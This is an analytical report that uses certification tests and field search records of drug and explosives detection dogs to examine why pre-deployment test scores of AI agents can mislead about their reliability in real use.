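# Certification tests and the reliability of deployed AI agents: the evidence from sniffer dogs

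## The question and the measures it needs

A certification test measures performance under conditions the tester controls, and people then rely on the result outside those conditions. The Idaho Supreme Court's *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (2026) concerned Payk, a drug dog that had to find every hidden drug sample with no false alerts to keep its certificate. Over fifteen days of police work, Payk alerted on seven vehicles, including Barritt's, and officers found drugs or evidence of drugs in three.

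Neither figure looks mistaken, but it is hard to say which of them describes how reliable the dog is, or whether they conflict at all. Developers of AI agents face the same difficulty when an agent does well in tests before release and then disappoints its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes this as an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice and often seem to overstate usefulness.

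### Dog teams and AI agents

A detection dog works with a handler, and the two are tested together, as Doty and Aspray (2021) note in *Mythic Infallibility of the Dog's Nose*, their study of drug dogs and American courts. The dog and handler therefore pass or fail as a team. An alert is the trained behaviour, such as sitting, staring or scratching, by which the dog signals that it smells a target. Other people learn of the alert through the handler. The *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025), a draft from the AAFS Standards Board, the American body that writes consensus standards for forensic work, defines an alert as a change in behaviour "as interpreted by the canine handler". A dog can smell the target and respond correctly while the handler misreads the response. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explosive detection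 canines in the field* that the handler's call decides the outcome either way, so a team's score combines the dog's errors with the handler's.

A dog team is certified when an organisation attests that the team has passed an examination of the relevant skills. Under the draft drug standard, a certificate covers one named handler with one named dog, so a handler with two dogs has to certify twice.

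An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a database, with little or no human direction between steps. Agents now modify code and manage databases, for example (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). A pre-deployment test is any test of an agent before release, whether or not it leads to a certificate. The result is usually an average, the share of the test tasks that the agent completed.

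Certification of an agent, meaning a formal pass from some organisation, would ideally cover more than average success. Rabanser and colleagues describe certification in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing as requiring a system to behave consistently, keep its failures within a limit of severity and degrade predictably under stress. An average success score measures none of these. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a prototype for outside audits, separates two further things that a certificate might cover: that the developer has a process for evaluating the model under realistic conditions, and that the model's performance carries over to real use. A developer could have a respectable process and a model that generalises badly, so it matters which of the two a certificate covers.

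### Four rates and two documents

Suppose a dog team sniffs 1,000 cars and mechanics then take every car apart, whether or not the dog alerted. The counts below are invented.

| | Drugs in the car | No drugs in the car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alert | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of cars that had drugs in them before the dog gave any sign: 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent.
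- The detection rate is the share of targets present that the team found: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The false alert rate is the share of target-free cars that drew an alert: 90 of 900, or 10 percent.
- The hit rate is the share of alerts after which the searchers found the target: 90 of 180, or 50 percent.

Statisticians call the base rate "prevalence" and the detection rate "sensitivity". The hit rate is a field estimate of what they call "positive predictive value". The term "hit rate" can confuse readers who go on to the research literature. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the share of targets found, which this report calls the detection rate.

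A certificate gives rates for the columns of the table. The assessor decides how many targets to hide and how many blanks to set out, and records the team's response to each. Karpinsky and colleagues divided correct alerts by the number of times a target was present, and false alerts by the number of blanks and distractors (items with a smell of their own that the dog should ignore). A log of searches covers only the top row, because officers search the cars that draw an alert and wave the others on. The log can't distinguish the 10 cars with undiscovered drugs from the 810 clean ones, so nobody can calculate the detection rate from it.

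The false alert rate cannot be calculated from field data either. Lazarowski and colleagues explain that an assessor can count the blanks a dog sniffed and passed over in a line of boxes, but a dog searching freely meets an unlimited number of possible odour sources, so there is no total to divide by. The share of alerts that are correct needs no such total, so it is the measure that field data can support.

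If the same team is tested on 50 boxes that contain drugs and 50 that do not, at the same rates it alerts on 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, so 90 percent of its alerts are correct. On the road the figure was 50 percent because drugs were rarer there, even though the dog performed equally well. A certificate showing a 90 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false alert rate and a log showing that half the searches after an alert found nothing would therefore both be accurate.

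The rarity of drugs cannot explain Payk's results. If the team's false alert rate were exactly zero, the top right cell of the table would be empty and every alert would lead to drugs, however rare they were. But officers found no drugs in four searches out of seven. Perhaps the team's false alert rate on the road was above the zero it showed in the test, which a short test cannot rule out. Or perhaps the dog was responding to odour left by drugs that were no longer there, since drug dogs learn to respond to an odour and officers can record only what they find.

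If a search finds nothing after an alert, the alert is therefore unverified, and the evidence doesn't establish that it was a mistake. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021) calls this a "non-productive response". Its definition covers both false alerts and responses to residual odour (the smell of a substance that is no longer there), and adds that the two "cannot be distinguished in an operational environment". The 90 alerts on empty cars in the table could all be errors or all be correct responses to residual odour, and the log would be the same. If they were all correct, half the searches would still have found nothing, even though the dog, the handler and the assessor had all done their jobs properly.

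People differ on which of these figures they call "reliability". The draft drug standard combines four senses in one definition, including getting the same result on repeated trials, a high chance of alerting to the target with a low chance of alerting to anything else, and evidence that establishes "a fair probability" that the odour is present. That last sense resembles probable cause, the US legal standard for a search, which requires a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime. The AAFS Standards Board's *Presentation of Canine Detection Evidence in Court*, also a draft, includes only repeatability and the two chances of alerting. Because it leaves out the hit rate, a dog could fully meet this definition even if most of its alerts led officers to nothing.

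### The same measures for AI agents

Applying the four rates to AI agents takes some inference, because most agent tests set a task to complete and have no equivalent of an empty car. The rates fit closely when the agent gives a verdict, such as whether a code file contains a security flaw. The detection rate is then the share of flawed files that the agent flags, and the hit rate is the share of flags that engineers confirm. For open-ended work, the agent's report that it has finished is the closest equivalent of an alert, and the share of those reports that are true is the closest equivalent of a hit rate.

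An agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at it on Tuesday, so we also need a measure of consistency, which is whether an agent gives the same correct result when someone repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues measure something closely related. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. The result is 1 if every task either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds exactly half the time.

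Take an agent that always completes eight tasks out of ten and never completes the other two. Its average success is 80 percent and its score on this measure is 1. Another agent completes each of the ten tasks in 80 percent of runs. Its average is also 80 percent, but its score is 0.36. The users of the first agent can learn which two tasks to keep away from it, and the users of the second can learn nothing of the kind. (Since the formula gives full marks for failing every time, the number means little without the success rate beside it.)

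### Three meanings of "overstate"

People who say a test overstates reliability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the score is wrong. The handler may have guessed from the assessor's behaviour where the samples were, or the AI agent may have seen the test questions during its training. The fault is then in the test, and repeating the same test without the leak would expose it by producing a lower score.

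They may mean instead that the score is right but doesn't measure what the user needs to know. A clean repeat of the test would then give the same score. For example, the certificate of the dog team in the table describes how the team responds to targets and blanks, while the driver wants to know how likely an alert is to be correct. With AI agents, the mismatch is more often in the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent completes 95 percent of routine requests and 40 percent of messy ones. On a test that is four-fifths routine, it scores 84 percent. For a customer whose requests are seven-tenths messy, it completes about 57 percent, even though it is just as good at each kind of request.

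Several recent papers attribute much of the AI gap to mismatches of this sort. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), real tasks follow a different distribution from test items and are typically more complex and varied, so a single overall score is a poor guide to tasks unlike those in the test. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) is more guarded, suggesting that unrealistic test scenarios "may" explain at least some of the disparity. That caution seems right, because it is easy to show that tests differ from work but harder to show how much of the shortfall this difference explains.

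The remaining claim is that performance itself drops after the test. A dog may search less carefully after weeks without a find, and an agent may run into software that behaves differently from the test version. In such cases the detection rate really is lower in use, but a search log cannot show it. Measuring the drop requires hiding known targets under working conditions and counting how many the team finds.

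Karpinsky and colleagues made part of the needed comparison. They tested 56 teams of explosives dogs and handlers in the searches in the 2021 explosives standard and in scenarios meant to resemble real deployments. At two of the three sites, the teams found about the same share of targets in both. At the third, they found 44 percent in the standard searches and 30 percent in the scenarios. This is some evidence that realistic settings alone don't severely reduce performance, although the handlers knew throughout that they were in a trial.

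A changed mix of tasks and a drop in performance can be hard to tell apart, because both can lower the average success rate. Comparing success rates on the same kind of task under the same conditions helps distinguish them. The remedy depends on the problem. A leaky test needs repair, a score that measures the wrong thing needs a second measure alongside it, and a real decline calls for retraining or closer supervision.

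It is also possible that the test is accurate and the field record is misleading. The US Supreme Court came close to this view in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), where it held that controlled tests are the better measure of a dog, and the Idaho Supreme Court followed it in upholding the search of Barritt's car. A similar argument exists for AI. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, lists ways in which data from deployed systems can mislead. For instance, the recorded event may not represent the ability in question, or the number of opportunities for failure may be undefined. A search log has both defects, because it records drugs found, although the dog's skill is detecting odour, and it omits the cars that drew no alert.

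### Why dogs

Detection dogs are a useful comparison for AI agents for three reasons. Assessors test them against written criteria, with targets in known places. An alert often leads to a search, which physically checks many of the team's positive calls. The result can also end up before a judge, where the defendant has strong reason to attack the dog's record and the prosecutor to defend it. Barritt, for example, obtained the fifteen days of reports on Payk because he asked for them and the trial court ordered the state to hand them over.

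The record still has weaknesses. The handler in *Harris* recorded only the alerts that led to arrests. Doty and Aspray argue that American courts have paid too little attention to whether drug dogs are reliable, and that much of the evidence comes from handlers, police agencies and certifying bodies with an interest in the answer.

Others have compared dogs with computers before. Doty and Aspray offer an "irreverent parallel" between people working with dogs and people working with computers, because both dogs and computers are information tools. Legal scholars have likened police algorithms to drug dogs because both are black boxes that turn inputs into a signal of suspicion. These comparisons concern privacy, search law and the quality of information. They do not show that an AI agent's test score fails for the same reasons as a dog's.

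A sniffer dog has one narrow job and works with a handler, while an AI agent may have thousands of different jobs and nobody watching. A developer can run the same agent on the same task a hundred times in an afternoon, which no one can do with a dog, and can replace the agent with a new version overnight. The analogy therefore has to be checked separately for each cause of the gap. If a handler's unconscious signals inflate a dog's score, that is a reason to look for a similar effect in tests of AI agents, but only evidence from agents can show that it happens there.

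## What a dog team must do to be certified, and what a pass proves

American detection dogs take many different certification tests. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed handlers of explosives dogs, 62 of whom completed the questionnaire. Certification was compulsory for 92 percent, and 74 percent held a certificate from a national body. Only 14 percent had certified their dog under Standard 092, the AAFS Standards Board's 2021 explosives standard.

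Under most schemes, a certificate covers one dog with one handler and lasts for a year. *Scientific Validation of the Reliability of Detector Dog Teams* (Heller, Almirall and colleagues, 2004) reported from a national conference that detector dog specialists were already recommending both rules. The schemes differ much more on how many targets a team must find and what happens if it fails.

### A test under Standard 092

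An assessor who does not routinely train the team runs the test. The assessor hides the explosives, usually at least a quarter of a pound (about 115 grams) of each, and leaves them for at least half an hour so that the odour can spread. Before the dog starts, the handler describes its alert to the assessor. The targets must cover six families of explosive over the whole test, including TNT, ammonium nitrate and black powder.

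An ordinary explosives team has to search luggage or parcels, rooms and vehicles. It also takes at least one further search, such as open ground, an aircraft or a line of scent containers. The AAFS Standards Board sets these minimum conditions:

- Luggage or parcels: at least ten items, with two or more targets but no more than one for every five items, and a distractor in at least one item. The team has two minutes for every ten items.
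- Rooms: at least three, with no more than one target in each and at least one room blank. The team has a minute and a half for every 100 square feet and may go round twice.
- Vehicles: at least ten, with no more than one target for every five. The team has about two minutes for each vehicle.
- Scent line-up (optional): at least 18 identical containers, including six or more targets and six or more distractors. The team may search each container twice.

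According to a note in the standard, passing the line-up "does not indicate proficiency in operational environments".

The handler knows the rules of each search but not how many targets there are or where they are. The assessor knows both, which makes the search single-blind. At least one search should be double-blind, meaning nobody present knows the answer.

To pass, the team must find at least 90 percent of the targets with a false alert rate of no more than 10 percent, both in each search and over the whole test. In the scent line-up, it must find every target. On a test of the minimum size, with two targets in ten suitcases, the team must find both, because finding one would be only 50 percent. One false alert among the other eight suitcases would also fail the team if the assessor counts each suitcase once, because the false alert rate would be 12.5 percent.

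After passing, the team must train for at least 16 hours a month, although handlers told Sucher and colleagues that organisations vary in how they monitor this. A team that fails must complete a documented plan of corrective training before it tries again.

### How other tests differ

The North American Police Work Dog Association, a large national body, sets out its rules in its *Bylaws and Certification Rules* (2023). The association's own accredited trainers test its members. In the explosives test, they hide three explosives in each of four areas, and the team may make one error across the 12 targets. The pass mark is 91.6 percent because 11 out of 12 is 91.67 percent. False alerts also count as errors, so the pass mark isn't purely a detection rate, and a team that finds all 12 targets but gives two false alerts fails.

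The drug test works the same way, with 12 to 16 targets depending on how many drugs the dog knows. Every search in it includes at least two blank areas. Neither test has a fixed time limit as long as the team is still searching, and in at least one search the people who know the answer must stay out of the team's sight.

The explosives rules set three targets per area, so a handler who has read them knows how many to expect. The association's trainers warn handlers that they can't return to an area once they have left it, partly to stop them from counting.

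The Idaho test that Payk passed, which allows no misses or false alerts, sounds stricter. O*NET OnLine, a US government database of occupations, lists a drug-dog examination with the same rule. The National Police Canine Association's *Updated Rule Changes* (2024) is more lenient, requiring contraband dogs to make three finds out of four from January 2025. In the explosives test of IPCA (2025), another certifying body, a row of 10 to 20 containers may hold zero to three targets, and a single false alert may fail the team.

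The 2025 draft drug standard from the AAFS Standards Board allows one miss or false alert across all the required searches. It also requires the team to find at least 90 percent of the targets in each search, and a search of vehicles or luggage contains at most two targets. On a test of the minimum size, the one permitted error can therefore only be a false alert, because any miss would put the team below 90 percent in that search.

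Schemes also differ in how independent the assessor is of the team. USPCA, an association of police dog handlers, chooses the chief judge of its national certification from outside the host's region. IACP's *Accelerant and Explosives Detection Canine Testing Protocols*, a resolution that has since expired, refers to a 1993 proposal by police chiefs to go further, with yearly blind tests by an independent third party, such as a forensic chemist.

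It is hard to say which of these pass marks is right. The 90 percent figure also appears in the guidelines of SWGDOG, the working group whose text the AAFS Standards Board started from. The Board says in the foreword to its draft drug standard that the document rests on expert opinion and that nobody has validated it.

### What a small test can prove

A pass does at least rule out guesswork. In a talk on testing detection dogs, Dunham (2019) used the formula for counting combinations to interpret test results. In the North American Police Work Dog Association explosives test, three of four rooms contain a target, as do three of at least eight vehicles and three of at least 20 bags. With the minimum numbers of vehicles and bags, there are 4, 56 and 1,140 possible arrangements. A handler who picked at random would get all three searches right about once in 255,000 attempts. A team that passes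 is clearly responding to something, although it could be the assessor's behaviour and not the explosive.

Showing that a team is nearly always right takes a much longer test. A team that falsely alerts on 10 percent of blanks would still search ten blanks without a false alert about 35 percent of the time, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. A team with a 26 percent false alert rate would do so about 5 percent of the time. By the usual 95 percent convention, a clean run on ten blanks is therefore compatible with any false alert rate up to 26 percent.

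More generally, the 95 percent upper limit *f* on the false-alert rate after *n* blanks with no false alert solves (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. An assessor needs 29 such blanks to show that the rate is below 10 percent, and 299 to show that it is below 1 percent. These figures assume that every blank is equally likely to draw a false alert and that each response is independent of the last, which makes the test look stronger than it is.

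The same problem affects the detection rate. A team that finds 11 targets out of 12 has scored 92 percent, but at 95 percent confidence its true detection rate could be as low as 66 percent.

In a fixed amount of testing time, an assessor has to choose between more targets and more blanks. Dunham argued that bomb-dog tests should focus on keeping misses rare, because a missed bomb may kill many people while a false alert may only delay a flight. A drug dog's false alert can lead officers to search an innocent person, which seems a good reason to give drug dogs more blanks.

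The number of targets also determines how hard a pass mark is to reach. The table below gives the chance of passing for three imaginary teams. Each team never alerts falsely and is as likely to find one target as any other.

| Pass rule | Team that finds 80% | Team that finds 90% | Team that finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 4 targets | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| All 4 of 4 targets | 41% | 66% | 81% |
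| At least 11 of 12 targets | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| All 12 of 12 targets | 7% | 28% | 54% |

The team that finds 90 percent of targets is about as likely to find all four in a four-target test as at least 11 in a 12-target test. So a rule like Idaho's could be lenient or very severe, depending on how many samples the assessor hides. The longer test also distinguishes better between teams, because the team that finds 80 percent passes the four-target test 41 percent of the time but the 12-target test only 27 percent of the time.

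### Second and third attempts

Retesting makes a pass weaker evidence of a team's ability. A team that finds 81 percent of targets and never alerts falsely has about a 30 percent chance of passing a 12-target test with one miss allowed. Given three tries, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If it passes, its score will be at least 11 of 12, or about 92 percent, which is about 11 points above its real detection rate, even if nobody cheats or makes a scoring error.

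Allowing retries makes a certificate weaker evidence that a team is reliable. Suppose half of all applicants find 81 percent of targets and the other half find 95 percent. If each team may take the test once, about three quarters of the certificates go to the better half. If each may take it three times, the better half's share falls to 60 percent.

These figures assume that the team is no better on its third attempt than on its first. Training between attempts can improve the team, which is presumably why Standard 092 requires a corrective plan. An immediate retest is harder to justify. Under the drug-dog rules of IPCA (2018), a team that misses one sample may try again the same day if the official decides that the handler was at fault and the dog needs no more training. That distinction may be fair for a trainer to draw, but it makes less sense for a certificate that covers the pair, because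 the same handler will be working with the dog on the job.

The North American Police Work Dog Association lets its trainers offer a retest in the area where the second error occurred. The trainers put out new targets, and the team must make no errors. With three targets in the area, the 81 percent team would pass the retest 53 percent of the time. A team that fails the retest must wait at least 15 days before trying again. But a team that is already certified loses its certificate if it takes the test again and fails.

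The certificate alone doesn't show whether a team passed on its first attempt. To find out, one needs the test sheets, which the association expects handlers to keep. They are worth asking for because a court may presume that a certified dog is reliable.

### What happened when working teams took the test

Karpinsky and colleagues made a first attempt to test whether Standard 092 predicts how well teams search. Their 56 teams came from police forces, government and private companies, and all the dogs were in service. They ran the trials at an office building in the Southwest in July 2024, a university in the Southeast in January 2025 and a prison in the West in May 2025.

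Over two days at each site, the teams did both the Standard 092 searches, which included two line-ups of 24 boxes, and six scenarios that imitated real work. In one scenario they checked eight people with bags, and one bag held a pressure cooker with explosives, including less than a gram of residue. In others they searched heaps of luggage, car interiors and open ground. All the searches were single-blind. The handler called out each alert, and one of two assessors immediately said whether it was correct.

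| Site | Teams | Targets found in Standard 092 searches | Targets found in scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest | 20 | 41% | 45% |
| Southeast | 17 | 62% | 65% |
| West | 19 | 44% | 30% |

Two teams left after a single morning, and none of the other 54 reached the pass mark. The best team found 88 percent of its targets, with a false alert rate of 6 percent. Teams at its site had an average of about 14 targets each in these searches, so one more find would probably have been enough to reach the mark. Seven other teams found more than 70 percent, and 36 of the 54 found half or fewer.

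The Southeast teams found the most targets but also had the most false alerts, 13 percent in the standard searches compared with 6 percent for the Southwest teams. Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the Southeast handlers may have been more willing to call an alert. If so, some of their lead in detection came from that willingness rather than from dogs that were better at recognizing the scent. This is a good argument for a pass mark that limits both misses and false alerts, as Standard 092 does.

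The results don't show that certified teams usually miss half the explosives they are sent to find. The researchers asked each handler for the year of the team's latest certification, but the main article doesn't relate the scores to it. If the participants resembled the handlers in the survey by Sucher and colleagues, most held a national certificate and few had ever taken this test.

Several factors may explain the low scores. Other certification tests are easier in some respects, such as having smaller search areas or no scent line-up. Four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, and some teams encounter them only once or twice a year, when another organisation hosts a certification. The outdoor searches in the Southwest trial took place at 32 to 36°C. In interviews with Sucher and colleagues, handlers at the other two sites complained that the cardboard boxes in the line-up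 moved about and that it was hard to remember which ones the dog had already checked. They also worried that earlier dogs had left traces. Some of the false alerts were on materials that trainers commonly use.

But awkward surroundings probably don't explain all the poor results, because teams also did badly in the line-up, which presents the odour in about the simplest way possible. Sucher and colleagues take this as a sign that some dogs had not learned the odours well enough.

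The parcel search shows how specific a team's skill can be. In the Southwest, the researchers filled cardboard boxes with packing material and office supplies and taped them shut. On the first day, only one team in 20 (5 percent) found one of the explosives in its taped box. Many handlers said they didn't normally train or certify with closed boxes, which is strange because a bomb sent by post would presumably be in a sealed parcel. In the Southeast, where the boxes had folded flaps, no tape and no packing material, teams found the same explosive 70 percent of the time on the first day and every time on the second.

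On the second day in the Southwest, the share of teams that found the explosive in a taped box rose to 67 percent, or 8 of the 12 teams that did the search. Only one team had found it the day before, so at least seven found what they had missed a day earlier. Weaker teams dropping out could therefore explain some of the rise, but not most of it. The seven teams could evidently smell the explosive through the tape and needed only a little practice.

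A certificate earned on open boxes would have been almost useless for predicting how these teams would do on their first attempt with taped ones. The baggage and parcel rules in Standard 092 do not mention tape, but the 2025 draft for drug dogs requires assessors to tape the top and bottom seams of cardboard boxes.

Practice did not help everywhere. In the West, detection of one explosive fell from 92 percent on the first day to 35 percent on the second. Karpinsky and colleagues offer no firm explanation. Testing those teams only on the first day would have led to a very different estimate of how well they could detect that explosive than testing them only on the second.

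### Whether a good score predicts a good search

A test that every team fails can still be a good predictor of performance in real searches if the teams that come closest to passing are also the best at those searches. Karpinsky and colleagues found some support for this. The eight teams with the highest detection rates found on average 79 percent of targets in the Standard 092 searches and 86 percent in the scenarios, where four of the eight found every target. Teams that did badly in the standard searches also tended to do badly in the scenarios. Only two teams clearly broke the pattern. They found between 36 and 50 percent of targets in the standard searches but 100 and 80 percent in the scenarios.

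Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that performance on the standard may predict performance in operations, and the near-equal averages at two of the three sites also support this. This is a good argument for demanding tests. If an agency knew only two dogs' scores on a test like this, it would do well to choose the dog with the higher score.

How much better it would do is less clear. By Karpinsky and colleagues' counts, each team had only four or five targets to find on average in the scenarios, so a single find could move its scenario score by 20 points or more. Differences between the sites, rather than the teams, may also explain some of the link. The Southeast had milder weather and easier parcels, and teams there scored higher in both kinds of search.

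The study also cannot show whether 90 percent is the right pass mark, because no team passed and so there was no group to compare with the teams that failed. The evidence supports using the score to rank teams, which is a weaker claim than saying that a certified team is good enough for the job.

The scenarios were also staged. Researchers chose the hiding places, the handlers knew they were in a trial, and most searches lasted two or three minutes. The standard searches and the scenarios took place on the same days, and every kind of explosive in the scenarios also appeared in the standard searches. These similarities alone would make the two sets of scores agree more closely than test scores agree with results at work. To learn how well Standard 092 predicts real searches, researchers would have to follow the same teams at work, where nobody can tell the handler straight away whether an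 alert is right.

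## What searches find after certified dogs alert

Without such a study, we can look at police records of what officers found after dogs alerted. Some of the largest come from the Australian state of New South Wales, where police lead dogs past people at stations, pubs and festivals, and from Illinois, where police lead dogs around stopped cars. In the largest of these records, about three in four searches found no drugs.

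### New South Wales

When New South Wales widened police powers to use drug dogs in 2002, it required the state's Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, to review the first two years. The Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covered 10,211 alerts by 17 dogs. Officers searched almost everyone the dogs alerted to and found drugs 2,664 times, or after 26 percent of alerts.

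The police Dog Unit trained all its working dogs every week and tested their accuracy every three months, but no outside body checked the tests. The dogs' hit rates still ranged from 7 to 56 percent. Those two rates come from only 57 and 180 alerts, but rates also differed widely among dogs with more alerts. One dog had a hit rate of 12 percent over 1,259 alerts, and another had 45 percent over 589.

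Some of the difference probably comes from where the dogs worked. Officers found drugs after 39 percent of alerts at dance parties, compared with 23 percent in pubs and other licensed premises. But an average dog working only in licensed premises would have had a hit rate of about 23 percent, so the type of place alone can't explain a hit rate of 12 percent.

For later years, NACDL and ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae*, which American defence lawyers and civil liberties groups filed in *Florida v. Harris*, cites a Sydney newspaper's figures for 2011. Lock and Bodkin's *Bad smell for drug-detection dogs at music festivals* reports police data on general and strip searches over the following decade. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) covers only strip searches, and a police answer in NSW Parliament's *Police Drug Enforcement* (2026) extends those figures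 to 2025.

| Searches after an alert | Number | Searches that found drugs |
|---|---|---|
| All searches, February 2002 to February 2004 | 10,211 | 26% |
| All searches, 2011 | 14,102 | 20% |
| General and strip searches, 2013 to mid-2023 | over 94,000 | 25% |
| Strip searches only, 2014 to 2023 | 6,716 | 40.4% |
| Strip searches only, 2024 | 355 | 61% |
| Strip searches only, 2025 | 213 | 62% |

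The strip-search figures are a poor guide to what usually happens after an alert. Under the police rules that Redfern Legal Centre quotes, an alert alone doesn't justify a search, and officers must also question and observe the person. A strip search needs even stronger grounds. Officers therefore selected the people in these rows and searched them more thoroughly than most.

The share of strip-searches that find drugs seems to depend heavily on that selection. In 2018, police strip-searched 1,522 people after an alert and found drugs on 33 percent of them. In 2023, they strip-searched 442 and found drugs on 67 percent. Officers probably became choosier about whom to strip-search, since the dogs are unlikely to have become twice as accurate in five years. Around 2018, police were also working towards a target of 241,632 personal searches of all kinds, which may have made them less selective.

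So the 62 percent for 2025 doesn't show that the dogs have improved since the 25 percent of the previous decade. The parliamentary question covered only statewide totals of strip searches, and the answer has no newer figure for general searches.

### Illinois

The Chicago Tribune's *Drug-sniffing Dogs In Traffic Stops Often Wrong* (2011) analysed state data on traffic stops by suburban police from 2007 to 2009. Officers found drugs or paraphernalia after 44 percent of all alerts, but after only 27 percent of those involving Hispanic drivers.

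The article doesn't give the number of searches behind either percentage, and the numbers for individual departments are small. McHenry County, which had the most alerts, recorded 103 searches and found something in 32 percent. Eight of the searches involved Hispanic drivers, and one of them found something. If the true rate for Hispanic drivers were also 32 percent, a result that low would occur by chance about one time in five.

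A much larger sample shows a similar pattern. ACLU of Illinois' *Exhibit 17 Statewide dog sniff hit rates 2012 2013* (2014) covers 9,087 searches after alerts, of which 61 percent found contraband. The rate was 64 percent for white drivers, 57 percent for Black drivers and 50 percent for Hispanic drivers. Hispanic drivers were searched 761 times, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

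The gap may arise because handlers expect to find drugs in Hispanic drivers' cars and pass that expectation on to the dog. It could also arise from how officers choose which cars the dog sniffs. According to ABC7 Chicago's *ACLU of Ill. reports racial bias in traffic stops*, Illinois State Police were more than twice as likely to use a dog when the driver was Latino. If officers did this on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those cars would have contained drugs, and even a dog team that treated every car alike would have had a lower hit rate for Latino drivers. Both explanations involve unfair treatment of drivers, but only the first involves a fault in how the team detects drugs.

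It isn't clear why the statewide hit rate was so much higher than the suburban rate a few years earlier. Different agencies reported, and "contraband" can include more than drugs. Illinois had no legal standard for dog teams at the time of the *Tribune* analysis, so some of these dogs may never have passed a certification test.

The share of alerts followed by a find can depend on what counts as a find, even within one log. HuffPost obtained 11 months of reports from one Illinois State Police dog unit, covering 136 alerts in 2007 and 2008. Officers found a measurable amount of drugs after 25.7 percent of the alerts, more than 10 grams of marijuana after 13 percent, and enough to charge someone with a felony after 10.4 percent.

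### Why a search may find nothing

When a search finds nothing, handlers usually say the dog responded to residual odour, and dogs certainly can. Alex Rothacker, who trained dogs for several Illinois departments, rubbed a bag of marijuana against a cinder block in front of the *Tribune*'s reporters, and two of his dogs then alerted on the block. Residual odour can also be strong. One New South Wales handler told colleagues that a person who had been around cannabis smelled of it much more strongly than a newly bought $50 bag did.

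Officers can blame residual odour for any empty search, even if the dog alerted at random. Rothacker knew which block he had rubbed, but officers at a railway station don't know who sat next to a smoker the night before.

The New South Wales police told the NSW Ombudsman that they knew of no scientific evidence that dogs alert to people who have merely been near cannabis smokers, but their officers regularly gave that explanation to people they had searched. Either many of these explanations were wrong, or the dogs were responding to a smell that the police said they had not trained them to find.

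A dog may also correctly detect a chemical when no illegal drug was ever present. NACDL and ACLU cite experiments in which drug dogs alerted to methyl benzoate, a by-product in street cocaine that also occurs in perfume and insecticide. Some dogs in the same line of research failed to alert to pharmaceutical cocaine, which contains very little methyl benzoate. Their brief argues for one side in a lawsuit, but the Ombudsman's records also contain 19 alerts on people carrying methadone, a heroin substitute that many of them held legally.

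Sometimes the officer misses drugs that are there. A handler described going back to a man colleagues had already searched and finding about 10 grams inside his bread roll. Other people hide drugs in their underwear, where a pat-down won't reach them, or drop them when they see the dog coming. It is hard to say how common this is, but hidden drugs seem unlikely to explain most empty searches. Even when police strip-searched people after an alert between 2014 and 2023, they found nothing on about 60 percent of them.

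Rothacker thought some of the false alerts were plain errors. He told the *Tribune* that residue alone couldn't account for them and that some handlers were lazy about training. The way handlers reward dogs at work may also encourage mistakes. The New South Wales police said handlers fed a dog only after confirming there were drugs, but the Ombudsman's observers saw handlers feed their dogs after nearly every alert.

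Police can avoid some of these empty searches by changing what they train dogs to find. Queensland left cannabis out of the training for its public drug searches because the smell lingers on clothes. New South Wales would have missed many of its drug finds by doing the same, since cannabis turned up in 84 percent of the cases in which officers found drugs.

### When an admission counts as a find

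In 4,456 of the New South Wales searches that found nothing, the person gave an explanation for the alert. Some said they had smoked cannabis that morning, while others said they had only been in a pub where people might have been smoking. The police counted all of these searches as successes and put the dogs' accuracy at about 70 percent. The Police Association of NSW, the officers' union, went further and counted every case as a success unless officers found no drugs and the person denied any contact with drugs.

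The Ombudsman's counts show how far the result moves under each rule:

| What counts as a success | Alerts | Share of 10,211 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| A successful prosecution for supplying drugs | 19 | 0.2% |
| Officers found drugs | 2,664 | 26% |
| A find, or an admission of more than being near smokers | about 6,200 | 61% |
| A find, or any admission | 7,120 | 70% |
| Everything except an empty search with a denial | 7,758 | 76% |

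The 61 percent is a rough estimate. It excludes the 21 percent of admissions that, according to the Ombudsman's audit of police reports, were only about being near other people who smoked. The Police Association's figure was about 80 percent, slightly more than these counts support. The 26 percent is slightly high because it includes up to 167 cases in which officers found only drug implements or prescription drugs. Without those cases, it would be at least 24 percent.

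There is a reasonable case for counting some admissions. If a man smoked cannabis an hour ago and a dog alerts on him, the dog has probably done what its trainers taught it to do. But many admissions in the audit concerned drug use weeks or months earlier, some more than a year earlier. Drug use that long ago is a much less believable explanation for the alert.

A more serious problem is that the police questioned only people the dogs had alerted to. An admission of drug use or contact with drugs is evidence that the dog was right only if other people in the same place would make one less often. An academic who wrote to the Ombudsman pointed out that 35.5 percent of Australians in their twenties had used an illegal drug in the past year. Many more must have spent time near someone who had.

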